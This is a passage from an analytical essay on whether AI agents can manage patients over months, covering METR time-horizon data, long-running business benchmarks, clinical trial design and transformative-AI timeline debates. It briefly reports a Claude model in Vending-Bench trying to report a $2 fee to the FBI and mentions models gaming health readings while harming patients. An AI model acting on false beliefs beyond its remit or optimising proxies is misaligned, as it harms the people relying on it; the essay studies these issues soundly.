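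Ord's model is attractive partly because it has only one number to fit, while METR's curve has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's 15. It fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. METR originally estimated that agent's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. From that estimate, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. At 27 minutes, the model predicts a 94% success rate. Opus 4.5 therefore failed more short tasks and fewer long ones than the model predicts from its 50% horizon.

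Ord has since abandoned the idea. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the hazard falls as a task goes on. If that were right, an agent that got through the first month of a patient's care would be less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao shows that METR's curve can't support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose that 35% of tasks at every length don't suit Opus 4.5. Its half-life is 25 minutes on those tasks and about 13 hours on the rest. Averaging the two groups gives 80% success at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches both readings. The hazard is constant within every task, but almost all the long tasks that the agent completes are ones that suit it.

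Repeated runs can distinguish these explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a 10-minute task four times in a row as a 40-minute task once. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao, citing an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, reports that in METR's data it is on average only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means that the hazard rises during a task.

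Zhao is cautious about it because human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty, and runs launched together may share the same faults. The result for the newer set of tasks also depends on how METR obtained the human times. To settle the question, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths.

People's success rate seems to fall more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on METR's tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then imply a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but that is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he notes that a mix of more and less capable people would produce the same pattern.

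### Repairing errors

The 37% in the 100-step example assumes that no error can be undone. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do damage, its chance of completing *n* steps with error rate *e* is:

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

If *e* is 1% and the agent repairs half its errors, it completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time, and its half-life is 693 steps, compared with 69 if it repairs none. Better repair can therefore lengthen the horizon as much as making a tenth as many errors.

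The insulin pumps depend on correcting their mistakes. A pump makes about 26,000 dosing decisions in 13 weeks. If each were right 99.99% of the time, only 7% of patients would go the full 13 weeks without a mistake. In practice, a slightly wrong dose affects the next few glucose readings, and the pump compensates.

An agent can also "repair" things that were right, for example by halving a patient's correct dose of spironolactone because of a spoiled blood sample. If an agent fixes nine in ten of its errors, wrongly changing one correct step in every 200 lowers its success rate over 100 steps from 90% to 55%.

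An agent also has to repair an error before it does harm. A coding agent can rerun the tests and learn within seconds whether its fix worked. But an agent that starts a patient on spironolactone learns her potassium level a week later, if she turns up for the test, and by then the error may have put her in hospital. So *r* depends partly on the task, and the same agent would have a higher *r* where feedback is fast and reliable than where it is late or ambiguous.

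### Two hours of work in three months

If the woman with heart failure has six 20-minute contacts with her doctor over three months, they add up to two hours of labour, well inside the horizons of current models. Ord's formula gives an agent with a 40-hour horizon a 97% chance of completing a two-hour task. Even if the agent's success rate fell as gradually as Opus 4.5's does as tasks get longer, the chance would be about 85%.

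Compounding errors don't make the task look hard either. An agent that made six decisions, each with a 99% chance of being right, would get all six right in 94% of cases.

However, the elapsed time is about 2,200 hours, and the doctor works for only 0.1% of it. During the rest, the drugs take effect, the patient may or may not take her tablets, and her kidneys may get worse. After each gap, the agent has to return at the right time with the right history and work out which of these caused the new result. If the patient misses the blood test, no result arrives to prompt the agent.

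Switching to elapsed time wouldn't fix the measure. By that measure, a calendar program that sends a birthday reminder every year for ten years has completed a ten-year task. Three months of treatment is hard because later decisions depend on the delayed results of earlier ones, and a single number for length doesn't measure the delay or the dependence.

METR has been open about how its tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes several differences that Kwa and colleagues listed, and they apply to patients as well:

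| METR's original tasks | A patient over several months |
|---|---|
| A program can score the result | Deaths and hospital stays, which may be partly luck |
| No other agents are involved | The patient, her family, nurses and a pharmacist all make decisions |
| Resources are rarely tight | Appointments and blood tests are limited |
| Few tasks punish a single mistake | One dangerous dose can kill |

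Kwa and colleagues also found that agents struggle in "messier" settings where they get no clear feedback. METR's November update adds tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the staff's judgement, unless an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful.

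Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of its employees' two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, and 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both figures had at least roughly doubled since March. But a model with a week-long horizon should do far better on a four-hour task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's trend would put it at several hours.

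Naam's figures rely on his own adjustments for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and METR's human times come from people new to the code, who can be much slower than an expert. That would account for perhaps a tenfold gap, but Naam finds a gap of more than thirtyfold. The kind of work also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run the company's models.

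Witkin goes further and argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, which seems too strong. A general agent that fails half of well-specified two-hour tasks probably couldn't run a clinic, so a long horizon removes one reason to doubt that an agent could. It is weak evidence for anything beyond that. It also isn't necessary for all long-term care, since an insulin pump manages glucose for months but couldn't do any of METR's tasks.

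### Tests that run for a year

Some researchers have built tests in which time passes and early decisions have consequences. The best known is Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays a daily fee, and negotiates with suppliers who may try to cheat it. Deliveries can be late. The score is the money the agent ends up with, averaged over five runs.

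A run of *Vending-Bench* takes about 2,000 turns, while the other benchmarks that Andon Labs' co-founder lists in a talk take 175 or fewer (Petersson, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 leads the three models that LLM Stats lists for *Vending-Bench 2*, with about $8,018, a figure that Anthropic reported itself.

Early agents sometimes failed in ways that a two-hour coding task would not reveal. In one run of the original version, a Claude model tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The agent had formed a false belief and kept acting on it, as a doctor might keep raising the dose of a drug without realizing that the patient has stopped taking it.

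*MerchantBench*, a 2026 test in which agents run an online shop for a simulated year, also compares them with people. Refunds, bad reviews and penalties arrive some time after the decisions that caused them. In 48 runs with eight language models, the best combination of model and software ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting. Others didn't respond to delayed feedback, or stored a wrong assumption in memory and became more committed to it.

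These are the failures to worry about with patients. If an agent neglects a shop, the lost sales appear in the accounts, but a neglected patient's high blood pressure can go unnoticed. Managing a shop is harder in some respects, though, because its competitors and suppliers may be trying to take its money. The 48 runs were spread over 16 combinations, or about three runs each, so the exact percentage for the best combination is not very reliable.

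A simulated year still takes the agent far less than a year, because the software moves the clock forward when the agent decides to wait for a delivery. This tests whether the agent can cope with a long history, but not whether it would resume work without a prompt after a real wait, or whether a model update during that wait would change its behaviour. The designers also decided how simulated customers respond to prices. A similar test for heart failure would need a simulator that accurately models the effects of four drugs over months and the ways patients fail to take them.

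Real shops avoid both problems. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic and Andon Labs launched Project Vend in mid-2025, with Claude running a small shop in a San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money over about a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, and customers talked it into discounts. Real customers, like real patients, do things that the designers of a simulation don't think of.

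By August 2025, agents were running seven machines in several companies' offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. For a fee, they could ask Andon Labs' staff to restock a machine or help with an order. The fee reduces the agent's recorded profit, so a shop that survives only through human help looks less profitable. Petersson's talk covers the successors, which include real cafés, stores and radio stations. Andon Labs turns the records of these businesses into tests that other models can repeat.

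A real business run by an AI, though, can't be compared with an identical one run by a person under the same conditions. If a café makes a profit, the reason may be its location rather than the AI's management. Studies with patients can make a better comparison.

### What a fair test of patient management needs

A fair test needs to measure what happens to patients, which for heart failure means deaths and hospital stays over at least six months, judged by people who don't know who or what chose the treatment. It also needs to assign patients at random so that the groups are comparable. If doctors decide which patients to hand to the agent, they will probably pick the stable ones, which will make the agent look good.

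The patients in the other arm need a human doctor, and their standard of care strongly affects the comparison. In the STRONG-HF trial, 15% of heart-failure patients on the fast schedule died or returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 23% under usual care. An agent that phones its patients every week might match the 15% through frequent contact alone. To test its decisions, the trial would need a third arm in which doctors or pharmacists follow the same fast schedule with as many contacts.

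Finally, the researchers have to record human help: how many minutes staff spent on each patient, who started each contact, and how often somebody overrode the agent. Two agents may both have 15% of their patients die or return to hospital, even though one needed a nurse to intervene for half its patients. The trial could also report the share of patients the agent had managed without a rescue after one month, two months and so on. This curve would resemble METR's but use elapsed time, and because researchers would follow each patient throughout, they would see the same task at many lengths. However, the most difficult patients tend to need a rescue first, so the hazard would appear to fall even if the agent never improved.

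The number of patients depends on the size of the difference. For event rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard formula for the number in each arm is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 23% and 15%, the answer is about 370 patients per arm. Other questions need more:

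| What the trial has to show | Assumed event rates | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent improves on usual care as much as the fast schedule did | 23% and 15% | 370 |
| The agent improves on usual care by half as much | 23% and 19% | 1,620 |
| The agent is at most 5 points worse than doctors on the fast schedule | 15% in both | 800 |
| The agent is at most 3 points worse than those doctors | 15% in both | 2,220 |

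Beating usual care is the easiest claim to prove, but good doctors on the fast schedule are a better standard. A margin of 3 percentage points would allow the agent one extra death or hospital stay for every 33 patients.

Doctors may also learn from the agent. If the same doctor has patients in both arms, she may start raising doses faster for everyone, which shrinks the difference between the arms. Assigning whole clinics to one arm avoids this but requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. With 20 patients per clinic and a typical correlation of 0.02 between their results, the sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.02, or 1.38, from 370 patients to about 510.

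Such a trial would also be slow. STRONG-HF recruited 1,078 patients between May 2018 and September 2022, or about 21 a month. At that rate, recruiting 740 patients would take three years, and the last one would need another six months of follow-up. A trial of GPT-4 that began when OpenAI released it in March 2023 would have finished in September 2026, the month in which GPT-6 Astra came out. Adding hospitals would speed up recruitment, but follow-up would still take six months.

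AI companies work on a much shorter timescale. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's interface for the summary it published in September. That is too short to see the effect of a single change in a patient's dose.

A trial could let the company update the model partway through and test the whole service, updates included. Clinics would buy it in that form anyway. But the result would be an average over several models, and a bad update halfway through could harm patients without showing up clearly in that average.

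Researchers could also measure something that changes sooner, such as the share of patients on full doses of an ACE inhibitor or similar drug after 90 days. The two groups in STRONG-HF differed so much on this measure that a trial with 20 patients per arm could detect the difference. A company could run such a trial on every new model. The measure would be a poor guide to safety on its own, though, because an agent that raised every dose on schedule and ignored the patient's potassium would score very well.

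## What patient management implies for transformative AI

Someone could use patient management to judge how close transformative AI is, with an argument in four steps:

1. AI has to be able to do much of the economy's work before it can transform society.
2. Much of that work takes a long time, has to adapt to results as they come in, and is partly physical.
3. Managing a patient over months is a clear case of such work.
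4. So while AI can't manage patients, transformative AI is not close, and once AI can, that is evidence that it is.

Several well-known writers on AI have defended ideas close to the first two steps, though none was writing mainly about patients. Their opponents mostly reject the first step because they think AI could begin to transform the world by doing only AI research.

If AI fails to manage patients over months, that shows transformative AI is far off only if transformative AI requires this ability. Success is evidence that transformative AI is near under a weaker condition. AI only has to be more likely to manage patients well when transformative AI is near than when it is far off.

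### Definitions of transformative AI

Transformative AI is usually defined as AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, took this to mean that the economy would grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to 32%.

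Other definitions require less, or something different. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky focuses on PASTA, his term for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". Cotra added "self-sufficient AI" in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

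| Term | What AI has to do | Does it require managing patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | Make the economy grow ten times faster | Probably, if the growth is to last |
| PASTA | Automate what speeds up science and technology | Partly, since medical research includes trials with patients |
| Automated coder | Be worth more to an AI company than all its human software engineers | No |
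| Self-sufficient AI | Survive and multiply without any people, repairs to its hardware included | No, but it requires physical work that is just as long |

The growth definition supports the first step best. Suppose AI did 75% of the economy's work at almost no cost and people had to do the rest. If everyone moved into the remaining quarter, and each product still took the same mix of work, output could rise at most fourfold. That is two doublings, or five years of growth at Cotra's rate. After that, growth would depend on automating the remaining work, which would include much of nursing and building. But the mix isn't fixed, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheap. Five years of very fast growth might also be enough to develop robots that can do the remaining work.

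### Effective horizon length

Cotra gave a reason to expect trouble with long tasks in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She asked how much computing it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody could afford it. In one family of estimates, the number of calculations is:

*C* = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of calculations the model makes per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words for a language model). *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *K* × *P*^α is the number of examples a model of that size needs to learn from. *H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

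A model that predicts the next word gets its answer almost at once. If a model runs a business and only the annual accounts show whether its strategy was good, each example costs a year of data. Epoch AI, in its summary of the report, gives the ranges Cotra considered:

| Horizon | Subjective time per example | Typical number of calculations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
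| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |

The other 35% went to different methods, such as counting all the computing that evolution did, and to the possibility that every estimate was too low. A long horizon takes about 100,000 times as much computing as a short one. Cotra expected the efficiency of algorithms to double every two to three years, the price of computing to halve every two and a half, and spending on the largest training run to double every two. At those rates, a 100,000-fold increase takes about 13 years, or longer if the trends slow, as she expected. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

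The woman with heart failure could count as either a medium-horizon or a long-horizon task in this table. Her three months of treatment include about two hours of contact with her doctor, and the weeks of waiting use no compute, so one patient provides roughly 7,200 subjective seconds of data, which is a medium horizon. But her outcome depends partly on luck, so one patient isn't enough to tell whether a change improved the model. A trial needs about 740 patients to detect an improvement as large as the one from the fast schedule in STRONG-HF. At two hours each, that is 5.3 million seconds, a long horizon. On Cotra's definition, patient management takes a lot of compute to learn mainly because the outcomes are noisy, and less because treatment lasts months.

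A developer could shorten the horizon by rewarding the model for good potassium and blood pressure readings, but, as with sepsis, the model might learn to improve the readings while harming the patient.

### Staying coherent over time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) lists calendar time, which Cotra's formula leaves out, as one of the obstacles. He calls a system a *t*-AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. His one-hour tasks include diagnosing patients, and his one-month tasks include founding a startup. He thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

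Ngo argues that staying coherent over time is hard even for humans, and that the longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more compute and more time, so developers can't collect as many examples. A company can run a million coding exercises overnight, but it has to wait three months to observe a real three-month course of treatment.

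He predicted that by the end of 2025, AI would write better multi-step plans than any human in many domains, while the best people would still be better at carrying out a plan over several days. He also said that written plans are of limited use, because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens, and adjust. This describes titration well. His view also fits the results of a study in which specialists preferred AMIE's plans to those of physicians, but the plans had no effect on the patients.

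Ngo was less accurate about timing. Assuming that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, he expected coherence over several days around 2029 or 2030. METR found a week-long horizon for GPT-6 Astra about three years before that, but only on software and research tasks, whereas a *t*-AGI has to be good at most cognitive work.

A reader who had helped design a new kind of lidar, a laser sensor, raised an objection in the comments that may matter more than the dates. Understanding the sensor had taken a month, as long as a person would need to summarise a 10,000-page book. He expected the summary to be far easier for AI, because understanding the sensor had meant building up concepts that nobody had written down. On this view, a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI unless we know what the person does in that time. Treating heart failure for three months is much closer to summarising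 the book, because the doctor learns some new facts about one patient and applies textbook knowledge to them. Treating an illness that nobody recognises would be closer to understanding the sensor.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks the basic problem with AI models is that they don't improve with practice as a new employee does, which nearly every job requires. By June 2025, he had spent over a hundred hours on AI tools for his own work, such as tidying up transcripts, and he rated the models five out of ten even at these short tasks. He compares using them to running a music school where each student gets one attempt at the saxophone, and the next student has to play from the teacher's written notes on what went wrong. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

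Written summaries can also lose the reasons for a decision. Patel reports that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out why they had made it. Similarly, if an agent's notes list a patient's dose as "spironolactone 25 mg" but don't mention that 50 mg had raised her potassium, the agent might see that the target is 50 mg and double the dose.

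Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well and adjusting. He thinks the difference is one of degree, with current models learning less well this way because they are poor at judging their own work and need many more examples. He adds that the main limit on most useful tasks is something other than on-the-job learning.

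Medicine is a fairly hard case for Patel's argument, because hospitals already rely on notes. A doctor who goes on holiday hands her patients to a colleague who has never met them, and most come to no harm. A current model can also easily read two hours of conversation and a few dozen test results at once. An agent could therefore manage one patient for three months without learning in Patel's sense, provided its notes include the reasons for its decisions. It would need such learning to improve from one patient to the next, but a system that starts out better than most doctors might be useful without it.

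Patel gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. A co-writer of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that they disagreed mainly about the second date. He put it at the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research before then. In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years and would arrive gradually. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less sceptical about much of this in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

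### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even a system that could do all of this might take decades to change the economy. They separate four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, people and firms deciding to use them, and the wider spread through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising firms. They argue that this last stage is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. They also call electricity a "normal" technology, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

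In his slides on the paper, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products. AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades, and each stage has its own speed limit. In another essay, he and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold would cause sudden effects.

Heart failure treatment is fairly good evidence that medical advances spread slowly, since few patients reach the target doses even though no new invention is needed. If a simple dosing schedule spreads this slowly, AI that does part of a doctor's job may spread even more slowly. But software can also remove some causes of delay, such as a clinic forgetting to arrange the next visit.

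Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes how technologies spread when people do the inventing, building and persuading. If AI does much of that work as well, the historical speeds may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) raises a less serious objection. It suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which is no reason to think it false.

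### Starting with AI research

Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, according to Stein-Perlman's *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). Her most important reason, given in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, undermines the first step of the argument from patients. She had pictured transformative AI as a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including science. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. If the field needed ten years to work out how to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year, and AI scientists could then work on robots and medicine.

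AI research is also well suited to AI because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments, many of which give a result within hours. It doesn't require physical work or patients, so Cotra thought that training on short tasks might be enough for AI to learn to do it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that a system able to develop its own successor would "utterly transform the economy".

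Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* questions whether better coding tools make such a loop inevitable. One limit is computing power. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, an AI that did all their other work instantly would only double the speed of progress. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up at most a tenth of their time, or if AI finds ways to learn more from each experiment. The largest training runs also last weeks, and a company can afford only a few. Whoever decides what to try in them has to act on slow and noisy feedback, as a doctor does.

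The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's estimates show rapid gains on its employees' research tasks, but the outside checks by METR's staff and by Naam are less favourable. METR (2026) also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so helping it takes longer each time. If it takes twice as long, the researchers have saved no time.

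In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She thought that firing them in January would have practically stopped progress. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity, but that she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out full automation.

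The research route seems a serious possibility, and it is the best reason not to treat patient management as necessary. The figures so far show agents making researchers faster at well-defined tasks, but none shows AI replacing the people who choose the tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) covers both sides, with one chapter on AI that "maybe" starts to build itself and another on AI that still struggles to run a business.

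### Ways around long and physical work

One could also accept that AI must do much of the economy's work but argue that this work can be split into shorter tasks. Cotra, who has since joined METR, observes that several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project divides fairly well, and teams nearly always divide projects that would take one person years. If an agent can reliably do 80 hours of work, a group of agents might therefore be able to do a project of any size, with some managing the others. She doubts that this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

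Splitting the work among agents saves labour, but it can't shorten a patient's treatment. Six agents could each handle one visit and pass on their notes, as doctors do. But a thousand doctors couldn't titrate the woman's drugs in a day, because her potassium takes several days to respond to each change. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's, has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, counting the horses in *Anna Karenina* takes a minute instead of the ten hours one reader would need, but treating heart failure still takes three months.

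An AI can delegate much of the physical work, as doctors do, but it still has to manage the people involved. In January, Cotra expected that by the end of 2026 AI would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but not a wedding for 100. The organiser can delegate the physical work for both events. The wedding is harder because caterers, photographers and guests all have to agree, and the plan keeps changing as they reply, which is a management problem that robots wouldn't fix.

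If AI delegates physical work to people, growth also depends on how many people are willing to do it. This would not prevent AI from managing a million patients, since their nurses already exist, but it would be an obstacle to an economy doubling every two and a half years. Cotra gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026 and noted that the world was making only about 10,000 humanoid robots.

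Simulation could give AI systems practice faster than real patients can. It has worked for diabetes. In 2008, the FDA accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua in place of animal tests for insulin-pump software. Diabetes is an easy case, though, because glucose sensors supply plenty of data for checking the model. A simulator of heart failure would be much harder to check, because patients take several drugs and sometimes miss tablets.

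Practice on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, expected that developers could train mostly on short tasks and then add a little practice on longer ones. He thought transformative AI might take around 10²⁹ calculations using 2020 methods, and that Cotra and others had something like 10³⁶ in mind. He also expected the growth of *t* to speed up, and METR's horizons have been doubling faster than before. But horizons measured on software tasks can't show whether the skill carries over to tasks with late, ambiguous feedback.

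### Capability and permission

An AI system might be able to manage patients but not do so because nobody permits, insures or pays for it. Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah just to take part in renewals, and the heart-failure agents in the ADVOCATE programme need the FDA's agreement before they can set a dose. Liability for an agent's mistake is also less clear than for a doctor's, because the developer, the clinic and the supervising physician could each blame the others, so a cautious hospital may prefer to wait. A clinic that earns a fee for each visit may also hold back, because it would lose money on an agent that makes visits unnecessary.

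If such obstacles would keep agents out of clinics until 2028 however good they are, their absence in 2026 is almost no evidence about their ability. Tests that need no permission, such as the simulated insurance and equipment cases, are better evidence. Claude Opus 5 passed every check in about half its runs on those cases. Many of its failures were about consent, so staying within what a patient has permitted is partly a matter of capability.

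Permission still matters for how fast the economy changes. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update argued that AI would need to make a great many decisions without human approval to have a transformative effect, and that governments might intervene. They let cars and electricity spread with little regulation, but they restrict nuclear power and human cloning. Another reader replied that politicians would probably react too late. However, an AI company doesn't need a medical licence or an insurer's consent to use agents in its own research. If AI becomes transformative through that research, slow progress in hospitals would give little warning of it.

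### Success with a single disease

Success at managing patients could also mislead. If the Atman Health agent had fewer deaths in a heart-failure trial than good doctors on the fast schedule, it would deserve wide use. But its treatment decisions come from thousands of criteria that people wrote for this purpose, so the trial would show that cardiologists' knowledge works well when a program applies it every day without fail. The insulin pump has already shown something similar, and people don't regard it as a step towards automating the economy.

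Success at managing a disease is stronger evidence of general ability when the developers had to build less specifically for that disease. Strong evidence would be one agent that manages heart failure, epilepsy and depression, including in patients who have all three, with guidelines to read but no rules engine. The evidence would be stronger still if the developers had left at least one of these diseases out of the agent's tuning.

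### Forecasts from task length

Several forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that these horizons would double every 170 days. It concluded that in about four years AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, and that AI research might then speed up substantially. Four years is about 8.6 doublings, enough to lengthen the time horizon from 26 minutes to a working month of 167 hours.

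Most newer forecasts predict earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, partly because of new METR data, and the AI Futures Project's dates moved slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. It also finds far longer horizons on software tasks that are easy to check, which is a reason for caution about expecting similar horizons in managing patients, whose treatment is hard to check.

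Cotra's forecasts show how hard the extrapolation is even for software. In January she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as a high estimate. By March she expected over 100 hours. Astra's measured horizon, about a working week, is already longer than the January forecast but well short of the March one.

Extending these trends to patients gives very different dates depending on whether a task's length is measured in labour or elapsed time. Three months of heart-failure treatment came within reach in 2025 if it counts as two hours of labour, because GPT-5's horizon was then three hours. If it counts as 2,200 hours of elapsed time, it is 5.8 doublings beyond a horizon of one working week. At one doubling every 3.6 to seven months, AI would reach that length between mid-2028 and early 2030. Neither date is a real forecast, because nobody has measured a trend for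 tasks that consist mostly of waiting for feedback.

### Necessary, sufficient or only correlated

Much of the disagreement is about how patient management relates to transformative AI. Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and then learns whether a general AI agent has passed a fair trial of managing patients by 2030. The percentages below are invented, but they show how much the person's revised estimate depends on the relation they assume.

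| Assumed relation | Chance of passing if transformative AI is near / far | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient management is nearly necessary | 95% / 30% | 58% | 3% |
| It is nearly sufficient | 70% / 3% | 91% | 12% |
| It is only correlated | 70% / 40% | 43% | 18% |
| AI research comes first, so it hardly matters | 40% / 30% | 36% | 27% |

Supporters of the original argument, who are near the first row, should change their minds if AI research becomes several times faster while the same agents still can't run a shop or look after a patient. People in the last row should reconsider if agents take over the coding but progress hardly speeds up because choosing the next large experiment requires the same skill with slow, noisy results that a doctor needs.

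Hardly anyone argues outright that managing patients well is sufficient for transformative AI, but readers can easily assume it when a headline reports that AI can do a doctor's job. To test this assumption, researchers could take an agent that has passed the heart-failure trial and, without retraining it, give it a different disease, then a job outside medicine, such as supervising repairs to a building. If it needed months of new engineering each time, its success with patients would be little evidence that it could do the work in the rest of the economy.

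The correlation is the easiest to check, because a company could repeat the small 90-day dosing trial for each new model. If models with longer software horizons also did better with patients, METR's trend would become a more useful guide to this kind of work. If software horizons doubled several times and patient results stayed the same, forecasts based on software would deserve much less weight for any job whose results come late.
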